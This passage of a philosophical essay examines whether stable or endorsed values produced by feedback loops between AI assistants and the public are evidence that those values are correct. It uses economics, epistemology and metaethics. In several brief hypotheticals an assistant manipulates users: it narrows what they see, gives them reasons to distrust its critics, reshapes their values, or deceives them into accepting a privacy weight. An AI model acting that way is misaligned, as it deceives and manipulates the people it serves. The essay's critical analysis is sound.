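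Putting $\pi^e=5$ into the true equation gives $U=5-(\pi-5)=10-\pi$, which is the bank's line. So the bank's model is exactly right as long as the public expects 5 per cent inflation, even when inflation accidentally comes out a little higher or lower than planned. It fails only for a lasting policy of zero inflation, because the public would then come to expect zero.

The bank would discover its mistake if its planned inflation varied enough, but a bank that is content with its policy has no reason to vary it that much. In the lecture's example, the accidents have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If planned inflation also varied, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the public saw each change coming, the slope of the fitted line would be about −0.01 instead of −1, according to a formula in Sargent (2008), *Evolution and Intelligent Design*. The bank would then aim for almost no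 inflation.

The outcome also depends on how the bank reads its data. If it uses unemployment to predict inflation, instead of the reverse, it settles at 10 per cent inflation in the same economy, and the data again fit its beliefs.

Real central banks have not stayed stuck forever. In Sargent's model, a chance run of shocks occasionally hides the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The bank then lowers inflation, which further weakens the trade-off in its data, although the old belief eventually returns. Sargent, Williams and Zha estimated that American policymakers kept revising their beliefs, and that by the 1980s their beliefs had changed enough to account for the fall in inflation.

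A successful policy can also hide the reasons for having it. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* presents a 2025 argument by Sargent and Noah Williams that this happened to the United States Federal Reserve. For decades the Fed had acted firmly against inflation, which made inflation seem to fade quickly on its own. Given that belief, waiting seemed reasonable when prices surged after the pandemic. In the lecture's reconstruction, a Fed with its beliefs from 2000 would have raised interest rates above 4 per cent before the real Fed had raised them at all. The lecture acknowledges that others attribute the delay to fiscal causes. Values could undermine their own support in the same way. If assistants warned everyone about data leaks and leaks became rare, later raters might see no point in the warnings.

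### Advice that the assistant never gives

Suppose an assistant always recommends convenient settings. Its reward model predicts that 60 per cent of users approve of this advice and that only 40 per cent would approve of advice that put privacy first, when in fact 75 per cent would. The developer collects a million ratings, and 60 per cent are positive. This matches the reward model's prediction for the advice users received, but leaves its error about privacy uncorrected. Another million ratings would only measure the 60 per cent more precisely. Users can't correct the error either, because they have never received the privacy-first advice.

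Real systems leave more room for correction because language models choose their words partly at random, raters compare different answers, and users can ask for something else. But two answers can differ in wording and still both favor convenience. In Wei and colleagues' model of retraining on users' choices, a slight preference was enough to eliminate one kind of output.

The timing of feedback can also hide the error. People rate advice within minutes, but keeping a medical record private may prevent a blackmail attempt years later. Because the attempt never happens, nobody gives the advice a good rating for preventing it.

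### Bubbles and echo chambers

In these examples, the missing evidence doesn't exist yet. In other cases, the evidence often exists, but people don't see it or don't believe it. Nguyen (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, argues that not seeing evidence and not believing it need different remedies.

An *epistemic bubble* leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. For example, people get news from friends they chose because they like them, and those friends mostly share their views. An *echo chamber* discredits outside voices. Its members trust each other far more than outsiders, and their shared beliefs include reasons for this distrust.

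Exposure to other views can burst a bubble, because people inside it have no particular reason to reject what they hear, whereas people in an echo chamber already have a reason. If a leader has told them that outsiders will deny the group's beliefs, each denial makes the leader seem right. Nguyen gives the example of an online forum whose members believed that a pizza restaurant was holding child slaves. When one of them went in with a rifle, found no children and gave himself up, the other members decided that he was a paid actor.

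Members of an echo chamber may be reasoning quite well. Nguyen describes a teenager raised in one who eagerly investigates new sources but judges each by what earlier sources taught. Because of this path dependence, someone who met the same evidence in a different order could reach the opposite conclusions. Nguyen thinks the way out is to restore trust in outsiders. Derek Black, whose father had groomed him to lead the neo-Nazi movement, left it after a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners.

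It is unclear how common echo chambers are. In 2016, Seth Flaxman and colleagues found that social media seemed to increase people's exposure to the other side. A year later, James Nelson and James Webster found that American liberals and conservatives visited the same news sites and spent similar amounts of time there. Some researchers concluded that worries about bubbles and echo chambers were overblown. Nguyen replies that such data are evidence only against bubbles, since people can read a newspaper every day and believe none of it.

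The reply is sound, but it provides no evidence that echo chambers are common. To show that, researchers would have to measure whom people trust and why. Nguyen relies mainly on a 2008 study of conservative media by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, and on personal impressions of groups ranging from opponents of vaccination to CrossFit enthusiasts. Bouwknegt (2025) adds in a master's thesis that researchers have defined the terms so inconsistently that their findings are hard to compare.

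Experiments on exposure to opposing views are also inconclusive. In 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow an account that reposted views from the other side, and the Republicans among them became more conservative. But when David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020, some of the viewers' beliefs and attitudes moved toward CNN's coverage. Most of the change faded after they went back to Fox News. So even the audience of a network that Jamieson and Cappella had studied was not closed to outside information.

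### Beliefs that absorb objections

A belief system can also protect itself without a leader or an enemy. Polanyi's main example in *The Stability Of Beliefs* (1952) came from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's study of the Azande of Central Africa. The Azande consulted an oracle by poisoning a fowl with *benge* and watching what happened to it. They believed that the poison worked only if someone had addressed it in ritual words. Polanyi found three reasons why such beliefs are stable.

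- *Circularity*: people answer each objection by relying on the rest of their beliefs. If someone questions those beliefs in turn, people defend them in the same way, so the whole system never comes under test at once.
- *A reserve of explanations*: when the oracle said yes and then no to the same question, the Azande had at least eight ways to account for it. Perhaps someone had gathered the wrong plant, or broken a taboo.
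- *Suppressed nucleation*: an alternative idea, such as natural poison, needs many examples to make sense. People dismiss each example as it comes, because they don't yet have the idea that would make it significant.

Polanyi, who had been a chemist, thought science relies on the same devices. Svante Arrhenius's theory of how substances split into charged particles in water plainly failed for common salt. For more than 30 years, chemists recorded the failures in their textbooks as "anomalies" and kept the theory, giving it up only when someone had worked out a better one. Polanyi still believed in science and rejected the oracle, but he didn't think a neutral description of how people hold their beliefs could justify that choice.

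In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, Boudry and Braeckman (2011) distinguish defences built into a doctrine from those its supporters add. If a doctrine includes the claim that demons cause all doubt, it has an *epistemic defence mechanism*, because anyone who accepts the doctrine already has an answer to doubters. An *immunizing strategy* is a separate argument that a supporter uses to protect a doctrine.

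One such strategy is to switch between a strong and a weak version of a claim. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named it the "motte and bailey", after a medieval castle whose defenders could retreat from the open land of the bailey to a tower on the motte. A developer might advertise that its assistant has good values. When critics object, the developer might say it only meant that users prefer the assistant's answers, which is all that user ratings support, and then go back to the original claim.

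### Which replies are legitimate?

People who defend a belief sometimes have to explain results that seem to contradict it, and their explanations may be correct. But if they could have explained any result equally well, no result could show them that the belief is wrong.

Polanyi describes a Soviet trial of twelve Poles, of whom only one refused to confess. The confessions counted as evidence of guilt. The refusal also strengthened the case, because it seemed to show that the other confessions were genuine. Probability theory rules out this kind of reasoning. If $H$ is a hypothesis and $E$ a possible result, then

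$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(H\mid \text{not }E)$$

Our confidence before we know the result is the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So a confession and a refusal can't both raise it. If we start at 50 per cent and think the two equally likely, and a confession would raise our confidence to 70 per cent, then a refusal has to lower it to 30.

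A legitimate reply to contrary evidence risks being proved wrong. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, so that reply failed.

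Many replies to a failed test can be either fair or unfalsifiable. In 1894 the chemist H. B. Baker began to report that extreme drying stops some chemical reactions. When others couldn't repeat this, supporters could say their samples were not dry enough, since drying sometimes took three years. This reply is fair if someone can measure the dryness independently. If the only sign of a dry sample is that the reaction stops, no failed replication could count against Baker's claim. Evans-Pritchard reported a reply of this second kind among the Azande. If a fowl died from *benge* that nobody had spoken to, they would say its death proved the *benge* was bad.

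Suppose a developer asks a group of people about an assistant's values, and they object. If the developer replies that they misread the question, it can check by asking again in clearer words, and may find that it was wrong. It might instead reply that they haven't used the assistant long enough to appreciate it. Long use could persuade them because the values are right, or because the assistant has changed what they value. Their agreement would look the same in both cases, so it wouldn't support the developer's reply.

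### What could a trusted assistant reproduce?

Bubbles are the easiest of these patterns for an assistant to reproduce. A short answer leaves most things out, and the user can't see what is missing. Users who compare answers may also take their agreement as confirmation, even though their information came from the same source. This is a small-scale version of the double counting in Qiu and colleagues' model.

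People may trust an assistant far more than other sources, but it would create an echo chamber only if it also gave them reasons to distrust its critics. Nguyen thinks people usually build or maintain echo chambers on purpose, because echo chambers are a source of power. Whoever writes an assistant's instructions could try to create one with a few sentences. This is harder if the assistant links to outside sources, because users can check what it tells them.

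Bad advice on values may be especially hard to detect. If an assistant is bad at arithmetic, its mistakes eventually show. Nguyen suggests that there may be no independent test for identifying a real expert in morality or aesthetics. People may come to trust an assistant because of its record on facts, then rely on it for moral questions where it has no record. In the "trust trap" in Tomašev and colleagues' model, people rely on an assistant because it agrees with them, which would make this worse.

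Polanyi described how a belief system keeps a reserve of explanations for its failures. The Azande had about eight for a failed oracle. With a language model, the reserve would be practically unlimited, because the model can write a new excuse for every complaint.

An assistant, however, can draw on a wider range of information than any closed community. Evans-Pritchard wrote that the Azande could not reason against their beliefs because they had no other idiom in which to think. A language model has learned from the writings of many traditions, so a user can ask it for the best objection from people they would never meet. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, GPT-4 talked with people about a conspiracy theory they believed and responded in detail to their reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. This is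 a better result than the theory of echo chambers would predict. It may depend on people seeing the assistant as neutral, since perceived bias can make a chatbot less persuasive.

An AI assistant's broad knowledge helps most when someone has already tried the alternative. A family in nineteenth-century China could have learned from such an assistant that women in other countries married with natural feet. But no amount of reading could have shown them how their own neighbours would respond if the whole village stopped binding feet, because someone would have to try it first.

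Suppressed nucleation, in which people who meet the same error never learn of one another, may be the mechanism that a broad view across conversations could do most to weaken. If advice about medical records turns out badly for one user, it looks like bad luck. Thousands of others may have had the same experience in separate conversations, but none of them can see the pattern. The developer could find it by searching all the conversations together, but only if it sorts complaints into categories that allow for the error. If its software files them all under "user changed settings", the developer will miss the pattern too.

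## Is coherence or stability evidence that values are correct?

A developer whose loop has settled might argue that its values are probably right, because wrong ones would have run into trouble by now. The argument works only if wrong values are less likely to settle than right ones. Bayes' theorem gives the exact condition. Let $C$ mean that a value profile is correct and $S$ that it is stable. Then

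$$\frac{P(C\mid S)}{P(\text{not }C\mid S)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(S\mid C)}{P(S\mid \text{not }C)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often correct profiles settle with how often incorrect ones do. The table shows its effect on someone who starts 50 per cent confident that a profile is correct and then learns that it is stable.

| Correct profiles that settle | Incorrect profiles that settle | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
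|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 9 | 90 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 45 per cent | 2 | 67 per cent |
| 98 per cent | 95 per cent | 1.03 | 51 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 90 per cent | 0.67 | 40 per cent |

A loop that would stabilise almost anything has a ratio close to 1, as in the third row. Many modelled loops and customs are like this. A no-regret learning method reaches a stable mixture however the public reacts, and punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. The fourth row could apply when conditions keep changing, because the correct value then changes too. A profile that stays the same for decades may have stopped responding to the world.

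With the figures in the third row, a failure to settle would be more informative than success. Of the correct profiles, 2 per cent fail to settle, compared with 5 per cent of the incorrect ones. A failure to settle therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and would lower confidence that a profile is correct from 50 per cent to 29 per cent.

Even if a loop was bound to settle somewhere, where it settles might be informative, because in Hardt's model the resting point depends partly on the signal, meaning what people would express without the AI. But the resting point also depends on the strength of the feedback. A resting point of 0.8 could result from a signal of 0.2 with a feedback strength of 0.75, or from a signal of 0.8 with no feedback. Someone who doesn't know the feedback strength can't tell which signal produced it, and the signal may be a prejudice.

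### Do beliefs support each other by fitting together?

Settled values often fit together well. If a public gives privacy a weight of 52, its laws, its software and the advice parents give their children may all match that weight. According to *coherentism*, a belief is justified by its fit with a person's other beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik Olsson, describes two standard objections to coherentism. The *isolation objection* is that coherence is purely internal to a system of beliefs, so it can't show that the system matches anything outside it. The *alternative systems objection* is that other systems could be just as coherent and contradict the first. For example, a public at 68 could have laws and software that match 68.

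Laurence BonJour defended coherentism in 1985, arguing that justification belongs first to whole systems of beliefs. He tried to connect these systems to the world by giving a special role to beliefs that arise spontaneously, as perceptions do. Even he did not think coherence was enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* notes that he added a condition about the believer's own perspective.

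C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because they are unlikely to have all invented the same one. He thought each witness needed at least a little credibility, but BonJour, who adopted the argument, thought independence was enough.

Michael Huemer in 1997 and Olsson in 2002 used probability theory to show that Lewis was right. Suppose two witnesses each draw a suspect's name from a hat, and both draw John's. Each report was just as likely if John is innocent as if he is guilty, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so even a thousand such reports would have a combined ratio of 1. If each report has a ratio even slightly above 1, agreement raises the probability that John is guilty, and more agreeing witnesses raise it further.

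Huemer later decided that this proof misstates what independence means. Using different definitions of independence and of worthless testimony, he showed that agreement between individually worthless witnesses can raise the probability of their story, though not that it must.

In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a different problem. Suppose Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly, but if Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin, the set becomes more coherent. Yet all three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two are, so Klein and Warfield concluded that coherence doesn't lead to truth. Luc Bovens and Olsson found the flaw in 2002. Rick's report is itself evidence, and once we count it, the three claims together can be more likely to be true than the first two were before he spoke.

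Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even if the sources are independent and each has some credibility.

In a simple example, two independent witnesses accuse John, and each had a 60 per cent chance of accusing him if he were guilty and a 40 per cent chance if he were innocent. John is now 69 per cent likely to be guilty if he was one of two equally likely suspects, but only 20 per cent likely if he was one of ten. Yet the witnesses' agreement is more striking with ten suspects, and its coherence on Tomoji Shogenji's well-known measure is 10, compared with 2 when there are only two suspects.

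Now suppose the witnesses are still right 60 per cent of the time, but a mistaken witness picks at random from the nine innocent suspects. If they agree on John, he is 95 per cent likely to be guilty. So agreement is stronger evidence when mistakes scatter than when they cluster. Lewis assumed that they scatter, but moral mistakes that come from a shared prejudice would cluster.

Coherence can still be a useful rough guide. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, more coherent sets of beliefs were usually more probable, on almost all the established measures of coherence. Incoherence is often a good reason to re-examine one's beliefs. If a model gives privacy a weight of 52 in one answer and 80 in another, its developer has found a problem, but removing the contradiction wouldn't show which number was right.

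### Twenty people who agree

Suppose 20 people all say that an assistant should never share medical records without asking. Assume that there is a right answer and that each person finds it 60 per cent of the time. One person's answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. The ratio for all 20 answers together is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, if the people judged independently, but only 1.5 if they all repeated one source that is itself right 60 per cent of the time.

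| Independent sources behind the 20 answers | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60 per cent |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69 per cent |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88 per cent |
| 10 | 58 | 98 per cent |
| 20 | 3,300 | 99.97 per cent |

We rarely know for certain that people judged independently, and even a small doubt greatly weakens the evidence from their agreement. If there was a 1 per cent chance beforehand that all 20 would repeat the same source, the ratio falls from 3,300 to about 1.5. This is because unanimity is strong evidence that they share a source. Twenty independent people who are each right 60 per cent of the time would all agree only about once in 27,000 tries, whereas people who repeat one source always agree.

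A split vote of 14 to 6 would be better evidence here. Twenty people repeating one source couldn't produce it, and if the voters judged independently, its likelihood ratio is $1.5^{8}$, or about 26.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The number of followers adds no support to his opinion, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when another person repeats it uncritically. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that judging a view by how many people hold it is often a bad idea, but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument always holds.

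Jennifer Lackey objects to such a principle because people may check a source before they rely on it. Barnett discusses her objection in *Belief Dependence*. If Chad copies an exam answer from Beth because he has reason to think she is good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is. Barnett therefore asks whether we could have predicted the agreement. If we could have been certain in advance that two people, or twenty, would give the same answer, their answers together count as one.

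This rule also covers people who never copy each other. In Barnett's example, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, while one person, Dawn, judges by its head movements. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the millions say male and Dawn says female, we should consider the two answers about equally likely, because only one method supports each. In *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, Lahno proves that a majority of equally competent experts isn't necessarily authoritative when they all rely on one source, even if they judge independently.

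People who consult the same language model are in much the same position as the millions who watch the strut. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people whether an assistant should share location data by default, and 88 say yes. If all 100 judged independently and were each right 60 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio in favour of sharing would be $1.5^{76}$, or about 24 trillion. But suppose 80 of them asked the same model and repeated its yes, while the other 20 judged independently, with 8 saying yes and 12 saying no. If the model is also right 60 per cent of the time, the ratio is $1.5\times1.5^{-4}$, or about 0.3. The poll is then evidence against sharing by default, and would lower someone's confidence in that policy from 50 per cent to 23 per cent.

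The model may be a better judge than any one user, since it learned from a vast number of people. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, the ratio in the poll rises to about 1.8, which weakly favours sharing. Some users may also have thought the model's answer over and would have rejected a bad one, in which case their agreement is some evidence for it, as Lackey's objection implies. But if the developer trains the next model on these 100 answers as if they were all independent, the old model's answer counts 80 times. When people then agree with the new model, the developer learns very little it didn't know before the poll.

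### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers also adjust beliefs until they fit together. In *reflective equilibrium*, a method John Rawls described in 1971, a person starts with considered judgments about right and wrong, made calmly and with no personal stake. They then look for principles that explain these judgments. Where the two conflict, they revise one or the other until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

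Critics say the method only makes a person's initial prejudices more coherent. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think firmly held moral beliefs are credible, so the result might be a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pointed out that someone could start from the considered judgment that killing at random is a duty. Rawls accepted that the outcome can also depend on the starting judgments or the course of the reflection. In a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order and wording of moral problems affected even professional philosophers' answers, and expertise on the problems didn't reduce the effect.

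Defenders reply that this is mainly a problem for *narrow* equilibrium, in which people find principles that match their initial judgments and revise little. In *wide* equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant findings from psychology and other sciences. Someone who learns that a judgment depends on the order of the questions can correct for it. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that considered judgments are credible enough to start from, and that background theories and other people's beliefs then remove prejudice from them.

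Thomas Scanlon gives a more modest defence of the method. He thinks a person can carry it out conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the result. If two people reach different equilibria, they should go back to where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. This seems right, but it means that an equilibrium gets its support from the reasons for each revision, and its stability adds little.

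Norman Daniels added an *independence constraint* because he saw that a wide equilibrium can be circular. Under this constraint, a background theory supports a principle only if the theory rests at least partly on something other than the judgments that the principle explains. Suppose a developer defends a privacy weight of 52 with the theory that sharing data is part of a normal friendship. If the only evidence for this theory is that people who give privacy a weight of 52 share data with their friends, the theory gives the weight no extra support. Records of how often shared data led to blackmail could provide independent evidence.

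A loop between AI and the public could look like a wide reflective equilibrium while being a narrow one. People may encounter many arguments and learn what others believe, as the method requires, but if one assistant supplies all of it, the range may be narrower than it appears. Some philosophers, including Alice Baderin, have proposed testing theories against the public's judgments, partly because those judgments don't depend on philosophers' principles. By the same reasoning, the public's judgments would be a poor test of a model that people have consulted for years, because they would no longer be independent of it.

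### Views that survive criticism

The best case for treating stability as evidence comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill thought we may rely on an opinion when, "with every opportunity for contesting it, it has not been refuted". He argued that human judgment deserves trust only because people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, so the means of correction must always be at hand. He noted that even the Catholic Church would not declare someone a saint before hearing from a "devil's advocate".

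In Bayesian terms, open criticism makes a view's survival stronger evidence that it is correct, because wrong views become less likely to survive. Suppose a round of serious criticism overturns 5 per cent of correct views and 60 per cent of incorrect ones. Surviving one round then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.4, or about 2.4, in favour of the view being correct. If the view survives five rounds that each bring new objections, the ratio is about 76, which would raise a confidence of 50 per cent to almost 99. But repeating the same objection for five rounds adds little evidence beyond the first. And if critics have to keep quiet, so that wrong views last as often as correct ones, survival is no evidence of correctness, however long a view lasts.

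Mill's argument requires more than legal permission to criticize. Someone has to think of the objection and be willing to voice it, and other people have to hear it, because, as Mill says, facts and arguments must be brought before the mind to have any effect. People must then be more likely to give up a view in response to a sound objection than an unsound one. This is hard to guarantee when AI takes part in the debate, since in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

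A practice can also survive among people who dislike it. Footbinding lasted for centuries, but parents who disliked it kept it up to get their daughters married, so its survival doesn't show that anyone had answered the objections to it. Similarly, people may keep a default privacy setting they dislike because changing it would stop their apps from working.

Mill thought that a view that has met every challenge is still far from certain, and has only done as well as the current state of human reason allows. He also warned against trusting a view because everyone around us shares it. The causes that make someone a Churchman in London, he wrote, would have made the same person a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Similarly, a person who grew up where the loop had settled at 52 would have been just as sure of 68 if the first model had been different.

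### When a belief makes itself true

Some beliefs pass every test of accuracy because people make them true by accepting them. In *But Mom, Crop-Tops Are Cute!*, Haslanger (2007) imagines a 12-year-old girl who tells her parents that crop-tops are cute and that girls who wear track suits to school are dorks. Her parents disagree, but in one sense she is right, because the pupils' shared reactions determine who counts as a dork at that school. A girl who ignored those reactions would be mistaken about her surroundings.

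Haslanger draws a puzzle from this. The girl should believe what is true. But the shared belief makes it true, and it would be better if it weren't true, because the fashion sexualises young girls and leaves others out. So it seems she should also not believe it. Haslanger thinks it is partly right to say that the girl should believe it as a matter of fact and reject it as a matter of morality, but that this answer misses something. The division into cute girls and dorks is, on Haslanger's view, itself misleading, unlike the division into girls who are on the track team and girls who aren't.

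Accuracy is an especially weak test where people can create the facts they report. Haslanger imagines a school where everyone follows the rule of agreeing with Hannah, a student, about what is cute or boring. Anyone who follows the rule will be right about what counts as cute there, because Hannah's opinion settles it. The rule is perfectly reliable, but that doesn't make Hannah's taste good. If everyone in a society adopted an AI assistant's view of which personal details are embarrassing, that view would be reliable in the same way.

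The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* describes how Haslanger and Rae Langton applied similar reasoning to beliefs about women. We learn the nature of many things by watching how they regularly behave. For example, someone whose ferns die without water concludes that ferns need water, and waters them. Haslanger argued in 1993 that this method goes wrong when powerful people cause the behaviour they observe. Men who force women to be submissive may observe the result and conclude that women are submissive by nature. That conclusion is false, and it makes attempts to change the arrangement look pointless.

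Langton also criticised the true part of the belief, arguing that a belief should come to fit the world. If men have the power to make women behave as men expect, the world has instead come to fit the belief. The belief that women are submissive would then be true but unjustified, because it is true for the wrong reasons. *Women's Objectification and the Norm of Assumed Objectivity* (2008) accepts that the method produces false beliefs about women's nature but denies that it produces true, unjustified ones. This denial has some merit, since a visitor who had no part in the arrangement could observe women's behaviour and form a well-supported belief about it. But the visitor would have no more reason than anyone else to think the arrangement was good.

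The same could happen with privacy. Suppose a model reports that people don't mind sharing their location. App makers read this and stop letting users refuse, and soon nearly everyone shares their location without thinking about it. A survey would now confirm the report. If the model's developer concludes that people are indifferent to privacy by nature, it makes the mistake Haslanger described. The narrower claim that people now share their location without complaint is correct, but it gives no reason for an assistant to encourage them to share it.

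A critic of such an arrangement needs a standard that the arrangement didn't produce. Haslanger considers two ways to find one. Some communities may form beliefs better than others, for instance because they allow more open inquiry, although each community may judge this by its own standards. Alternatively, a critic can argue from a fact or value that both sides already accept. In the privacy example, people who no longer mind losing privacy may still object to blackmail.

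## If people endorse the values the loop gives them, does that make those values right?

People's approval of a value may be weak evidence that it is correct, but some philosophers think that what is right depends on what people would accept after proper reflection. If a public that has settled on a privacy weight of 52 still approved of it after careful thought, these philosophers might have to accept that 52 is right for that public, even though a sampling accident helped produce that number.

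### When a procedure makes the result right

*Realists* think moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, just as the Earth orbits the sun whatever anyone believes. *Constructivists* deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that truths about what we ought to do depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions.

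John Rawls, who brought the term into moral theory in 1980, had earlier used gambling to show how a procedure can make its result right. If people place a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is, and doesn't have to pass any separate test.

The accident behind the 52 doesn't rule out the loop being a procedure of this kind, because gamblers' winnings depend on luck too. But gamblers know they are betting and choose to take part, whereas the people in the privacy example didn't know that an assistant was changing their views. Anyone who treats the loop like a series of fair bets has to show that it is fair. People's contentment with the result can't show this, because a cheated gambler who hasn't noticed may also be content.

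Most constructivists also require much more than approval. In an example from Markovits and Walden, June likes a smelly shoe. Her liking it doesn't make the shoe valuable or give her a reason to keep it, unless her preference survives rational scrutiny. Under Thomas Scanlon's stricter test, an act is morally wrong if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. A survey in which 90 per cent of users approve of their assistant's values meets neither standard, because the users may lack information, not have compared those values with other things they care about, or never have considered an alternative.

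### Korsgaard and Street

Constructivists disagree about how much this scrutiny can settle. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Immanuel Kant, argues that it commits everyone to morality. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer by relying on roles in which they value themselves, such as artist, citizen or friend. These roles give people reasons only because people endorse the roles on reflection, so they must also value their capacity for reflection, which Korsgaard calls their humanity. Others have the same capacity, so it would be incoherent not to value it in them too. On Korsgaard's view, even a Mafioso with a firm sense of who he is fails as a rational agent, because he can't justify his conduct by principles that everyone could adopt.

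Critics object that needing a capacity doesn't commit someone to valuing it. Something can make value possible without being valuable itself, as cheap ink can make a great poem possible. David Enoch raised a different problem in 2006. If morality comes with being an agent, someone might ask why they should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who does much the same things without accepting an agent's commitments.

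Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that value comes from valuing, but denies that reasoning alone leads to any particular moral conclusion. On Street's definition, people have a reason to do something if the judgment that they have that reason "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" their other judgments. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) describes Street's example of two simple organisms, one that values only its survival and one that values only its death. If they come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason to avoid it and the second has a reason to eat it, even if neither knows about the poison. In Street's view, neither organism's values are wrong, because nothing outside the organism sets a standard for them.

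Street still leaves room for mistakes. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) gives the example of Laura, who orders bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered. If her other values count against eating endangered species, she had a reason not to order it, even though she approved of her choice at the time.

### An ideally coherent Caligula

In 1999 Allan Gibbard described an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the relevant facts, and nothing else he values counts against torture. Korsgaard would say he can't be fully coherent, because he values his own humanity while denying the value of other people's. Street accepts that he could exist and that he would have reason to torture people. On her view, everyone else might have excellent reasons to stop him, but he would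 not be making a mistake.

Many philosophers think this counts against Street's view. Michael Bratman argued that, in our ordinary thinking, Caligula has no reason to torture, however wholeheartedly he supports it.

Hopster defends Street partly by questioning that intuition. Someone who fully understands what torture does, can imagine other ways to have fun and still sees no reason against torture would be very strange, so our intuitions about him may be unreliable. The historical Caligula was probably much less coherent than that, and may have been wrong by his own standards. Hopster also cites experiments in which people treated morality as only partly objective. In a 2011 study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, people were more willing to accept that both sides of a moral disagreement could be right when one side came from a very different culture or from another planet.

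These replies are less reassuring when a loop can change people's values. Caligula seems alien because people start from similar values. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes Street's view that this similarity is contingent and depends on a shared human nature. A loop acts on some of the values people share, so over time it could produce a society whose values are coherent but would seem alien to us now. The experiments describe how people think about morality, and a loop could change that too.

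James Lenman, whose view is close to Street's, tries to rule out torture for fun by requiring people to deliberate with one another. This works well against a lone Caligula, but a loop could give everyone deliberating the same values.

### Two societies that reject each other

Suppose two societies started with the same kinds of people but different initial AI models. In the first, the loop settled on the rule that neighbours and employers may read anyone's medical records, and on the belief that people who object must have something to hide. In the second, it settled on the rule that nobody may read them without permission. Call their members the Sharers and the Keepers. Each society approves of its own rule and has heard and rejected the other's arguments.

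| View | What makes a rule right | What follows for the two societies |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Facts that hold whatever anyone values | At most one society is right, and approval doesn't decide which |
| Kantian constructivism | Principles to which rational agency commits everyone | Both must respect each person's capacity to reflect and choose, which counts against exposing people without their consent |
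| Humean constructivism (Street) | What follows from a person's own values and the facts | Each rule may be right for the people whose other values support it |
| Cultural relativism | The norms that a society accepts | Each rule is right at home |

Only relativists think people's actual approval is enough to make values right. Their view implies that reformers are wrong until enough people agree with them. A Sharer who campaigned for privacy, for example, would be mistaken by definition until then.

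Greif argues that Street's view is also a form of relativism, since it makes the truth about a person's reasons depend on that person's values. This seems right, but Street's version leaves more room to criticise the values people hold. A Sharer whose employer dismisses her after reading about an illness may realise that the rule conflicts with her belief that people should have a fair chance at work. If that belief matters more to her, she had a reason to reject the rule even while she supported it.

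Kantian constructivism gives firmer limits but may not give an exact answer. Onora O'Neill argues that people can't all adopt principles that would undermine the agency of some of them, which rules out coercion and deception. She also thinks that many moral questions need further argument, and the choice between a privacy weight of 52 and one of 68 could easily be one of them. But a Kantian could still object to an assistant that deceived people into accepting either weight.

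David Copp's constructivism holds that moral truth depends on what it would be rational for a society to choose, given its needs, values and circumstances. The Sharers and the Keepers have much the same needs, since sick people in both must be able to see a doctor without fear of losing their jobs. These shared needs would limit which rules either society could rationally choose, but the rational choice also depends on each society's values, which the loop has shaped.

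Hopster suggests that a moral judgment is more objective if it follows from a wider variety of standpoints. If both societies object to blackmail, that objection has a better claim to objectivity than either society's rule on medical records. But the agreement means less if one assistant has already made everyone's standpoints similar.

### Can a standpoint judge the loop that formed it?

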